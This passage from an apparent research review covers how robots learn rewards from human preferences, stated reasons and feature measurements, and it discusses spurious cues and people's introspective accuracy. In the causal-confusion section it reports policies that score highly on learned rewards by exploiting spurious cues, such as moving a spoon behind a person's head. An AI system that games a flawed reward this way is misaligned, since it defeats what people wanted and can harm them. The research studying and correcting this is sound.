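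Simulations by Merker and colleagues show this loss. When one property was unclear, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. The robot kept increasing the weight of the named property without learning how to balance it against the rest. Some participants felt the same problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named property, and another preferred to balance the properties without help. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention again once the robot has resolved its main uncertainty, but they haven't tested when to do it.

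### Learning from what people leave out

Basu and colleagues ask for a single property and use the answer only to compare its contribution with those of the others. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collect more feedback and infer more from it. For each pair of examples, a person says which is better overall, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered to the decision. Their work is on mushrooms and flights, not robots.

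The training combines two penalties, both based on the Bradley–Terry formula:

total penalty = (1 − m) × penalty on overall choices + m × penalty on feature-by-feature choices

The first is the usual penalty for overall comparisons. The second applies the same formula to one feature at a time, which is possible because the reward is a weighted sum. It compares only the points each example gets for that feature. The number m sets the balance between the two, and 0.5 worked best.

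The features a person lists as important provide further training data. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, Peng and colleagues infer that weight didn't matter. The program can then swap the two mushrooms' weights and assume that the person would still prefer the same one. Swapping a different combination of unmentioned features gives another artificial pair. If the person mentions one of six features, a single answer can produce up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 artificial pairs.

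In the kitchen table example, this method gives the same bound as an importance answer. In pair 2, the owner prefers B and mentions only force. Swapping the path lengths turns pair 2 into pair 1, and recording B as the winner there implies that a newton of force matters more to the owner than 7 cm of path. Swapping the path lengths in pair 1 produces pair 2, which teaches the robot nothing.

With more properties, the inference can go wrong. Suppose B beats A by 2 points on force, 1.2 on path length and 1.2 on duration, and the owner mentions force because it mattered most. After the program swaps the other two properties, B is 2 points ahead on force and 2.4 points behind on the other two combined. The owner would prefer A, but the program records a preference for B. Swapping is safe only if the unmentioned properties together count for less than the mentioned ones, and people who give a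 short answer may not have checked that.

Peng and colleagues chose to swap only the values that appear in the pair, which assumes that the difference didn't matter in this case. Inserting any possible value would be less cautious, because it assumes that the feature never matters. An owner who ignores path length when the wipes differ by half a metre might well object to an extra ten metres.

### Mushrooms and flights

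The experiments used linear contextual bandits, a simple kind of decision problem in which the program sees several options, chooses one and receives a reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen option's features, and the problem ends after that one choice. Peng and colleagues chose bandits because they involve no credit assignment or long-term planning, both of which a robot has to handle.

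In one task, a forager chose between mushrooms that varied in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The team made six reward functions, two each with one, three and six relevant features, and simulated people who answered perfectly. They tested learning from overall comparisons alone, with feature-by-feature choices added, with swaps added, and with both added. Adding both required the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward, and overall comparisons alone required the most. The gap was widest when few features mattered, which makes sense because people then leave most features unmentioned. The paper reports accuracy only as curves, so it gives no single figure for the reduction in pairs.

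The flight task used descriptions that earlier researchers had collected from people of what they wanted in a flight, such as a preferred airline or fewer stops. GPT-4, a language model, converted each description into a list of relevant features from the eight available. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than learning from overall comparisons.

The team also recruited 36 people to judge mushrooms, in three groups of 12. One group gave overall comparisons, another added feature-by-feature choices, and the last also described the important features. Each person answered 30 questions. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. But the researchers had trained participants to calculate each mushroom's score from a given reward function, so the answers didn't reflect their own tastes. Someone who has just calculated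 a score knows exactly which features contributed to it, while someone whose table a robot has wiped has to work out from a feeling what was wrong.

People who made feature-by-feature choices took longer than those who only compared whole mushrooms, and reported more difficulty and frustration. Puzzlingly, people who made the same choices and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in any of these over the group that only compared whole mushrooms. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is a more natural task. But each group had only 12 people and no one tried more than one method, so the results could also reflect differences between the people in each group. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the effort was equal.

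### Comparing many kinds of feedback

These studies each compared a richer question with overall comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested a broader range of six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. For every task, they generated 10,000 items of each kind, trained a reward model on each set and used that model to train a policy. Six of the ten tasks involved simulated walking or swimming robots, one involved an arm and three involved driving.

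Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best policies, and descriptions held up well when the team added errors. These results don't strongly support asking people about properties, because no real person gave any of the feedback and the descriptions didn't name properties such as force or speed. A program grouped similar situations and actions into clusters and labelled each cluster with its average true reward, so a description amounts to "moments like this one are worth 3.2 points".

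Using the same number of descriptions and comparisons also favours descriptions. A comparison covers two segments of up to 50 steps, whereas a description gives a number for what is in effect a single step, so we should expect 10,000 descriptions to teach more than 10,000 comparisons. Combining all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on one walking robot but did no better than average on another.

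Metz and colleagues gave every kind of feedback errors of comparable size, but real people are better at some kinds than at others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from simulations and tests with real users, that overestimating people's reliability badly harms learning and that estimating it separately for each kind of feedback helps. The best kind also depends on the person, and comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people act very poorly. The gap between 1.6 and 5.65 in the pilot by Basu and colleagues suggests that even one kind of feedback may need a new reliability estimate when the program asks an additional question with it.

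A robot can switch between kinds of question. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) measures the expected information from different kinds of interaction on a common scale, so that the robot can choose the kind as well as the particular question. If the robot also weighed that information against the person's time, as Bıyık and colleagues suggest, it could decide after each choice whether to ask which property mattered. It would ask if the owner preferred B in pair 2, but could usually skip the question in pair 1.

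## Can stated reasons keep a robot from learning the wrong cue?

Hwang and colleagues trained reward models for a simulated robot arm that was meant to pick up the larger of two cubes. In every training pair, the arm handled the larger cube in one trajectory and the smaller cube in the other, and the trajectory with the larger cube was preferred. But the larger cube was always red and the smaller one always blue, so a reward model could get every answer right by preferring red. The mistake would only show when a small red cube stood next to a large blue one. Hwang and colleagues tested whether adding a short reason to each preference, "the cube is larger", would prevent this mistake.

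### Good predictions, bad behaviour

A spurious cue can ruin a robot's behaviour even when its reward model predicts preferences almost perfectly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) were the first to study this problem systematically, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each of three simulated tasks, they used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

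| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most of the training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so how far back the spoon had moved predicted the preferences about as well as its distance from the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving back, and the policy earned high scores by moving the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. The test pairs came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training pairs, so they didn't expose the error. It became visible during reinforcement learning, which searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has compared.

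In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. It did far better when the team removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as the joint angles. But removing them requires someone to know in advance which inputs are irrelevant. A person who gives reasons can supply some of that knowledge with each comparison.

### Splitting a trajectory along the reason

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, works with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence or a trajectory, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions.

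1. A language model turns the task description and the reason into two arrows. Training doesn't change this model, so these arrows stay fixed.
2. A second network, which training does change, turns each trajectory into an arrow in the same space. The trajectory's reward is the dot product of its arrow with the task's arrow.
3. The program splits the trajectory's arrow into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it. Each part earns some of the reward, and the two amounts add up to the total.
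4. Training adjusts the second network so that the part along the reason predicts the preference by itself, while a further penalty restrains the part at right angles.

With φ for the trajectory's arrow, ψ for the reason's and θ for the task's, the split is:

φ_along = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ_across = φ − φ_along

reward = φ·θ = φ_along·θ + φ_across·θ

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the reason's arrow is (1, 1) and the task's is (1, 0), so the reward is the first number of a trajectory's arrow. Trajectory A lifts the large red cube and has the arrow (3, 1). Its dot product with the reason's arrow is 4, and the squared length of the reason's arrow, |ψ|², is 2, so the part of A along the reason is (4/2) × (1, 1) = (2, 2). Trajectory B lifts the small blue cube.

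| | Whole arrow | Along the reason | At right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Trajectory B | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Reward of A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward of B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The total difference of 2 gives A an 88 percent chance of winning, so ordinary training has little left to correct. But three quarters of that difference comes from the part at right angles to the reason, which may well represent colour. The part along the reason would by itself give A only a 62 percent chance.

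Suppose training moves B's arrow to (1, −1). B's total reward is still 1, so the ordinary penalty on overall comparisons stays the same. But B's arrow now has no part along the reason, and its part at right angles earns 1 point, the same as A's, so the whole 2-point difference between A and B lies along the reason.

ReCouPLe has two versions, which restrain the part at right angles in different ways. The equality version penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories' rewards at right angles, which is 1.5² = 2.25 before B moves and 0 afterwards. The inequality version only asks that the difference along the reason be larger than the difference at right angles. It puts the gap between them through the logistic function, which gives 27 percent before the move and 88 percent after it. Differences of 3 along the reason and 1 at right angles would also give 88 percent, so other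 properties can still affect the reward. (Both versions also limit how much of the reward can lie along the reason, since an arm that recognises the larger cube still has to learn to lift it.)

In the picking task alone, the network could fit every preference even if the direction for "the cube is larger" stood for redness instead of size. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained the network on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red when the arm had to pick or pull it, but blue when it had to place or push it. The stated reason was the same in every task, so the network needed a single measure that was higher for the preferred trajectory in all of them, which ruled out redness but not size.

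Every reported ReCouPLe result comes from training on two or more tasks. Saying "it presses more gently" would probably not be enough for the owner whose gentle wipes all used a yellow sponge. The owner would also have to give that reason in a task where the gentler trajectory had nothing yellow in it.

### Swapping the colours

After training, Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still scored the preferred trajectory higher. Guessing would give 0.50, and a model that relied only on colour would score close to zero. They compared ReCouPLe with training on the same tasks without reasons, and with a simple reason penalty adapted from Peng and colleagues' work on feature preferences. All figures are averages over three training runs.

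| Colour-swapped test | No reasons | Simple reason penalty | ReCouPLe, equality | ReCouPLe, inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, two tasks | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Placing, two tasks | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Picking, four tasks | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Pulling, four tasks | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Picking from images, two tasks | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Picking from images, four tasks | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

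The equality version did best in most of these tests, but it did worse in pulling, with 0.86 against 0.91. In the first four rows, the reward model received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. In the last two, it received camera images, and colour misled it much more. Without reasons and with only two tasks, it chose the wrong trajectory in five of six swapped pairs.

The simple reason penalty used the same reasons as ReCouPLe, but they barely improved its results in the two-task picking test. The penalty trains the network to give the preferred trajectory a longer part along the reason, but does not restrict what the total reward depends on, so the network can learn about size and still reward redness. When Hwang and colleagues removed ReCouPLe's restraint on the part at right angles to the reason, average accuracy on the two swapped tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.73, close to the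 0.71 of the model without reasons. So most of ReCouPLe's benefit came from preventing other properties from explaining the preference.

In the picking task, the model without reasons was less accurate than the equality version, even with ten times as many comparisons. It scored 0.69 with 2,000 pairs per task, while the equality version scored 0.73 with 200 and 0.91 with 2,000. The advantage was smaller in placing, where the equality version scored 0.75 with 200 pairs and the model without reasons scored 0.77 with 2,000.

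People may not need to explain every choice. The equality version scored 0.78 in picking when only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons. Hwang and colleagues compare this with 0.54 for a model trained on picking alone. The model trained on both tasks without reasons is a fairer comparison, and the gain over its score of 0.60 is still large. Replacing the standard sentence with 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.87.

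They also trained policies on the learned rewards in the colour-swapped scenes. ReCouPLe's policies succeeded more often than those of the other methods, most noticeably in picking and pulling. ReCouPLe had been less accurate on pairs in the pulling task, so accuracy on pairs doesn't fully predict how well a policy will do.

### Many reasons and an unseen task

The cube tasks had only one reason. Hwang and colleagues used more varied reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly" and "guides puck past wall", for an arm that moves a puck. They trained reward models on pushing the puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it past a wall to a goal. They then tested the models on lifting the puck to a goal with no wall, a task for which the training data contained no comparisons.

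Accuracy on this unseen task rose from 0.55 without reasons to 0.66 with the equality version and 0.63 with the inequality version. The test had 100 pairs, so the equality version got about 11 more right than training without reasons, but it still got about a third wrong. Accuracy also fell on one of the training tasks, pushing around a wall, from 0.89 without reasons to 0.84 with the equality version and 0.82 with the inequality version.

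In another test, the spurious cue was the background colour. When the colours were swapped, the model without reasons scored 0.37 on pushing and 0.23 on pushing around a wall. The equality version scored 0.71 and 0.76, and the inequality version scored 0.79 and 0.90. The inequality version probably did better because it is less strict. The two trajectories in a pair differed in several ways that mattered, and any one reason covered only some of them.

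A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and no physical robot took part. In the cube tasks, the program always preferred the larger cube and gave size as the reason. In the puck tasks, it calculated how many points each part of the known reward had contributed to the winner's lead, then picked a reason at random, with larger contributions more likely to be picked. This resembles the rule Basu and colleagues used for importance answers, except that the program kept the sign of each contribution, so it rarely named a property that counted against the winner. Its reasons were almost never false, though they were sometimes incomplete.

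### Reasons from people

Nayak and colleagues asked people to give reasons for their preferences about how a simulated off-road robot drives around obstacles to a goal. The annotators compared 350 pairs of trajectories and ticked one or more tags to explain each preference, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A small network learned from these answers to score each moment of a trajectory and to predict which tags the person ticked for the trajectory they preferred. The two outputs share a hidden layer, so learning to predict the tags can change what the score is based on. As with the simple reason penalty, though, nothing prevents the score from depending on something unrelated to the reason.

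The policy then learned from an ordinary task reward plus the learned score, multiplied by a strength of 0.1 or 0.2. Nayak and colleagues also tried a penalty on large or jumpy rewards, which needs no extra answers from anyone. It adds the average squared reward to the average squared change from one moment to the next. They tested reasons and this penalty separately and together:

| Reward model trained on | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Blind rating at 0.1 | Blind rating at 0.2 |
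|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Preferences, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Compared with preferences alone, reasons helped at both strengths, but the penalty helped more. Adding reasons to the penalty raised the success rate by about three points at the lower strength but lowered it by about eight at the higher one. With both reasons and the penalty, the robot kept the greatest distance from obstacles, so the lower success rate may be partly due to a more cautious route.

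These differences are small for the number of attempts. In a batch of 30, going from 66.7 to 73.3 percent means two more successes. In a separate comparison, a policy trained on the task reward alone succeeded 67.5 percent of the time, which suggests that preferences added nothing to success when used without reasons or the penalty.

For the ratings, three annotators compared pairs of trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which they chose that policy's trajectory. Reasons doubled the share at the lower strength and nearly tripled it at the higher one, a much clearer effect than the effect on success. But the penalty again did at least as well without reasons. The paper doesn't make clear which policies each policy was compared with, so the percentages are hard to interpret on their own.

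Such a crude penalty may have worked so well for navigation because a robot approaches its goal and passes obstacles gradually, so a sensible reward for driving changes gradually too. The penalty contains no information about what the owner wanted, and for wipe B it favours the wrong answer. The three ways of dividing the 3 points among that wipe's four stages all fit the owner's choice equally well. Giving all 3 to the wiping stage, which is the right answer, incurs the highest penalty, 2.25 for size and 6 for jumps. Giving them all to the return to rest incurs 2.25 and 3, and dividing them evenly incurs only 0.56 and 0.

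Nayak and colleagues didn't plant a spurious cue, so their experiment can't show whether people's reasons would have kept the robot from learning one. It does suggest that some of the apparent benefit of reasons comes from a general steadying of the reward, which can be achieved without asking people for reasons.

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) also collected explanations from people, but used them to find the moments that mattered in the behaviour of a simulated robot driving among pedestrians. A person who prefers one trajectory to another can add a sentence explaining why, for example that the robot kept further from people and moved more slowly. A language model matches the sentence to a list of features, here the distance to the goal, the distance to people and the speed. For each feature mentioned, it records whether the person approved and whether the value was high or low.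 The program then finds the stretch of the preferred trajectory where the robot was furthest from people and the stretch where it was slowest, and training raises the reward for both.

This helps with credit assignment, which the tags used by Nayak and colleagues don't address because they apply to a whole trajectory. It also keeps colours and backgrounds out of the highlights, since they aren't on the list. But if someone complains about another unlisted property, such as needless reversing, the program can't search for it.

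### Avoiding spurious cues without asking for reasons

More varied training helps even without reasons. In the image-based picking test, training on four tasks instead of two raised the accuracy of the model without reasons from 0.17 to 0.53. If someone suspects a misleading link, the most direct remedy is to record a few pairs that break it, as with the yellow sponge.

Better use of existing recordings can also help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built simple grid worlds with planted cues. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Because the agent stops at the goal in good trajectories, a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

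The method builds a complete ranking of trajectories. It picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking would be most informative, asks for comparisons until it finds that place, and infers the preference between that trajectory and every other one. A ranking of 20 trajectories without ties provides 190 pairs. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard method with the same number of questions, mainly because the reward model learned the wrong goal in fewer runs. The evidence is modest, with five runs per task, and every method failed when the agent had to find a particular door.

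A ranking helps only if some trajectories separate the cue from the goal, such as one where an obstacle stopped the agent halfway and the water went calm there. In the picking task, the larger cube was red in every trajectory, so no choice or ordering of pairs could have shown that colour didn't matter.

Merker and colleagues reduce spurious cues by asking a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. Their robot arm carries coffee past an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The demonstrations left accidental weights on these four objects, and the program moves them towards zero before it asks the person anything. This step alone improved on the standard method, though by less than their full method did. Asking people to focus on one property didn't correct the accidental weights, because their answers contained no information about the four objects. The language model could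 guess wrong, for example if the owner minds coffee being carried over the apple.

### Wrong and incomplete reasons

A bad reason can do more harm when a method ties the reward more firmly to the reason. Suppose the owner chooses a wipe because it was quick but says it was gentle. The simple reason penalty would still let speed explain the choice, while the equality version of ReCouPLe would train the reward model to explain the choice without speed.

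An incomplete reason causes a milder form of the same problem. In pair 2, wipe B was both gentler and shorter than A. If the owner mentions only force, the equality version pushes the reward model to give no credit for the shorter path. This does little harm if the owner mentions path length at other times. But an owner who always names only the most important property may never mention path length, and the robot may then learn to ignore it. The inequality version is safer here, which fits its better results in the background test. Hwang and colleagues list noisy reasons as a problem they have yet to study.

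The best evidence on deliberately wrong reasons comes from language models. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) trained a chatbot on pairs of answers and reasons the same chatbot had written beforehand. When the reasons were shuffled so that none matched its pair, the chatbot won less than 1 percent of comparisons with one trained on the original reasons and lost 99 percent. A chatbot trained on reasons changed to their opposites won 10 percent against the same baseline and lost 87 percent.

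Wrong reasons would probably harm a robot less than they harmed the chatbot. The chatbot was trained to write out the reasons, so mismatched ones taught it to produce irrelevant text, whereas a robot's reward model only uses reasons to score behaviour. The contests don't show whether wrong reasons are worse than none, because the opponent had learned from correct ones. The chatbot also learned faster from general reasons, such as clarity, than from detailed ones about a particular answer, perhaps because general reasons recur from pair to pair. This result may carry over to robots more easily, since ReCouPLe also depends on recurring reasons.

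### Do people know their own reasons?

Even a sincere person may give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Their explanations would have trained a reward model to detect a difference in quality that didn't exist.

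Other experimenters have secretly swapped what people chose. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes the first such study, in which people picked which of two faces they found more attractive and then had to explain their choice while looking at the other face. They reported the swap in only 13 percent of cases.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI-written answers, and in 200 cases the next page showed the answer they had rejected and asked why it was better. They missed 91 percent of the swaps. But their explanations were less fanciful than that figure suggests:

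| What the explanation did | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Was too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations were clearly made up to suit the wrong answer, and more than a third still described the right answer. Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu reports a manual check of the first round. Vague explanations may be the bigger practical problem for a robot. "Good response. I like it" gives ReCouPLe a direction in its space, but not a useful one. Made-up explanations are harder to filter out, because explanations from people who missed the swap resembled genuine ones in length and in the time people took.

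These experiments deceive people, which a robot asking for feedback wouldn't do. They show that people can produce a convincing reason without having acted on it, but not how often they do so after a comparison without deception. Wu's page also showed only one answer while people explained their choice, whereas a robot's program could keep both videos on the screen.

More direct evidence is fairly encouraging. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports several studies comparing the weights people said they gave different attributes with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described the method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists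 had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

Reasons are probably least reliable when the choice was close. *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) found that people confidently make up reasons for decisions that rested on weak internal evidence. A robot could therefore ask for reasons only after clear choices, and the results with a quarter of the reasons suggest that it might not lose much. Pair 2 is a good candidate because the owner can easily see that B is better, but they may still struggle to name a reason if force and path length mattered about equally.

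A person can also know why they chose a trajectory but be wrong about what happened in it. Suppose the owner watches two wipes on video and prefers the slower one because it looks gentler, although the robot pressed harder during it. The owner does want a gentle wipe, but training on this reason would teach the reward model to treat slow wipes as gentle ones.

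## How does a robot learn to recognise force or unnecessary motion?

A robot can respond reliably to a request for a gentler wipe only if it can tell which wipes were gentle. It can measure some properties with a sensor and a formula, but for others it needs examples from people, which help only if people can perceive the property themselves.

### Measuring force

Suppose the sensor in the arm's wrist reports the contact force F(t) many times a second, with a time Δt between readings. Two features summarise these readings over a trajectory:

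peak force = largest value of |F(t)|

accumulated force = Σ |F(t)| × Δt

The two features can rank the same wipes in opposite orders:

| Wipe lasting 30 seconds | Peak force | Accumulated force |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N throughout, except for one 20 N knock lasting 0.1 seconds | 20 N | 151.5 N·s |
| 8 N throughout | 8 N | 240 N·s |

Peak force is probably the better feature for an owner who worries about dents, and accumulated force for one who worries about worn varnish. Accumulated force rises with time, so a slow wipe measures as rougher than a quick one at the same pressure unless the program divides by the time in contact.

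Peak force depends on a single reading, so one faulty reading can ruin it. *SPICE* (2026), which describes a robot that reaches past branches, therefore takes the maximum of a smoothed touch signal. But smoothing also hides real knocks. The 20 N knock listed in the table averages 8 N over half a second, the same as the steady wipe.

### Measuring unnecessary motion

A simple feature for unnecessary motion is directness:

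directness = straight-line distance from start to end / length of the path

If the gripper ends 0.6 m from where it started after travelling 0.9 m, its directness is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. A straight path scores 1.

Some of the missing third may have been necessary. If a cup stands in the way and the shortest safe route around it is 0.8 m, only 0.1 m of the path was unnecessary. Dividing the shortest safe route by the actual path gives a fairer score of 0.89, but this requires the cup's position and a safe clearance around it. Directness is even less suitable for the wiping itself, because an arm that scrubs a spill and returns to its starting point scores zero, however efficiently it scrubbed.

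It helps to measure each stage of a task separately. For an arm that moves a drinks can, *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) calculates separate path lengths for reaching, grasping and carrying the can. The kitchen robot could similarly measure directness for the reach towards the spill but not for the scrubbing.

Smoothness describes how the gripper moves along its path. One version is the average size of its acceleration a(t) over T readings, with a negative sign so that higher is better:

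smoothness = −(1/T) × Σ |a(t)|

This feature favours slow robots. Following the same path in twice the time quarters every acceleration, so a score of −0.4 m/s² improves to −0.1. An arm that never moves gets the best possible score, zero. *RoboEval* (2025), a set of tests for robot manipulation, uses jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk is even more sensitive to speed, since halving the speed cuts it to an eighth.

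Features such as path length and jerk also tend to rise and fall together. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between five measures of a policy's predicted paths, including path length, a path-length ratio and jerk. If these features are as closely correlated in the trajectories people compare, their choices will hardly show which they dislike, detours or jerky movements. None of the 67 measures in that study tracked how often the robot managed to pick up the object, so a short, smooth path doesn't guarantee a good grasp.

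Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, suggest that people may penalise unnecessary motion across many tasks. That is plausible, but it is a premise of their method that they didn't measure. Even if it is true, a robot still has to learn which motion each task requires.

### What people can see

Video shows hesitation and detours well but barely shows force. *OSMO* (2025), which presents a glove that records touch, gives the example of someone dicing a carrot, where many different forces would look nearly the same on video. Raters have to infer force from its effects, such as a dent, a scraping sound or an object slipping. A sponge pressed onto a hard table may produce few such effects. In a wiping task, a robot policy trained on recordings from the glove did better than policies that relied on vision alone.

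People can see contact much better than they can see force. For *DexDuet* (2026), eleven raters watched a person handle an object, then chose which of two robots handled it the same way. In 251 of 264 judgements, they chose the robot with the better computed score for preserving the person's contact with the object. This score doesn't measure pressure, so a robot could do well on it while squeezing far too hard.

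Software may be able to get more information from video than people can. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoTac*, trained a model on over 5.7 million images paired with touch measurements. The model predicts the forces on human hands in first-person video with an average error below 0.06 N, at least in scenes like those it was trained on. Robot hands look different and have their touch sensors in different places. *Ego2Contact* (2026) describes a way to transfer such a model to robot hands, but it requires touch measurements from the robot. A robot without any force sensor would therefore need measurements already collected from a similar robot.

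### A policy that pressed too hard

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Then-stEer*, noticed excessive force because it damaged a steamer. They trained a two-armed robot to put a bun in the steamer and replace the lid. A policy made by ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a large pretrained model on examples of the new task) often pressed the lid down so hard that the steamer deformed. Their method, ATE, keeps the new actions close to patterns from the original training, and its policy deformed the steamer much less.

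The team then recorded the force at the wrist during one run of each policy, looking at the direction the lid pushes back. They subtracted the reading from the starting pose because a wrist sensor can also register the weight of the gripper. The force under the ordinary policy was larger overall and fluctuated more sharply, with unnecessary downward pressure when the robot grasped the bun and when it replaced the lid.

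One run per policy is weak evidence, and the difference in force may partly reflect the ordinary policy's general clumsiness. At one stage of training, the ordinary policy completed this task in 15 percent of attempts and the ATE policy in all of them. Neither policy was trained to be gentle, and the team describe the lower force as an unexpected benefit. Still, the recordings show that a force sensor can pick up what a rater would probably miss, such as the extra pressure on the bun, even if the rater might notice a crushed steamer.

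### Showing raters the measurements

If people can't see a property, the program can show them the measurement. Lyu and colleagues first asked 12 people to compare videos of a simulated arm moving a can. Six mentioned details that were hard or impossible to see, such as contact force, and one participant didn't notice the can bumping into the table. Participants said they would consider force if they had the information.

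The team then built FARPLS, a labelling system based on 11 features, including peak force, path length and smoothness. For each trajectory, it finds the feature furthest from the average, in standard deviations, and shows on a chart how unusual the value is. Buttons replay important moments, such as collisions.

In a test with 42 people, half used FARPLS and half had only the two videos and a progress bar. Each person compared 105 different pairs and saw ten of them again as a check on consistency.

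| Average per person | Videos only | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |

People using FARPLS were significantly more consistent but took 39 percent longer. The differences in effort and confidence weren't significant. People who had only the videos felt nearly as sure of their answers but changed them about twice as often.

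In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 21 people who had only the videos said they had overlooked contact force. Six said they had overlooked path length, two the smoothness of the path, and none the collisions. This fits the idea that people notice wasted motion much more readily than force, though some still miss it.

It isn't clear how much of the gain in consistency came from showing the measurements, because FARPLS also changed the order of the pairs and displayed praise after consistent answers or a suggestion to take a break after inconsistent ones. Consistent answers also aren't necessarily better, since a person who always picks the faster robot and ignores force will be very consistent. The charts show only each trajectory's most unusual feature, so they don't always include force, and some participants wanted the invisible features highlighted every time. Lyu and colleagues didn't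 train a reward model on the answers, so they couldn't test whether a robot would learn more from these answers.

### Judging force by its results

Some tasks leave visible evidence of how the robot controlled its force. When a robot peels an apple with a knife, pressing too hard can produce a thick peel, and pressing too lightly can make the blade slip off. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used the peel to teach a robot arm with two cameras and a force sensor at its wrist.

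A policy first learned to imitate strokes that a person had made by steering the arm. For each half-second of these strokes, an expert then put the thickness of the peel into one of six categories, judging by eye from the wrist camera's images. The expert also scored each whole stroke from 0 to 9 for overall quality, including the length and continuity of the peel. The expert made no pairwise comparisons.

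A lookup table converts both labels to values between 0 and 1, and the program combines them:

reward = α × thickness value + (1 − α) × quality value

The weight α on the thickness value is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. Suppose the peel is slightly too thick at one point in a stroke that is otherwise long and thin. For an apple, the thickness value is 0.8 and the quality value is 1, so the reward is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.83. For a potato, the same label has a thickness value of 0.5, so the reward is 0.63. If the thickness value is below 0.1, as it is for an excessively thick piece, the program ignores the quality score, so a good stroke can't make up for the excess thickness.

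The refinement has three steps:

1. A reward model learns to predict the combined reward from the camera images, force readings and actions. On strokes it hadn't seen, it ranked pairs in the same order as the expert's labels over 90 percent of the time.
2. The original policy stays fixed, and a small second network learns to add a correction to each of its actions.
3. The corrections move the robot towards the actions in the recorded strokes, with much more influence for those that earned a high reward. A penalty keeps the corrections small.

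The robot learns to imitate the best parts of the recordings more closely, rather than experimenting with new ways to peel. Lin and colleagues compared the refined policy with the original and with policies refined on only one kind of label. They counted a peel as a success if its quality score was above 3.

| Policy | Apple: success | Apple: average score | Potato: success | Potato: average score |
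|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Refined on thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Refined on quality only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Refined on both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

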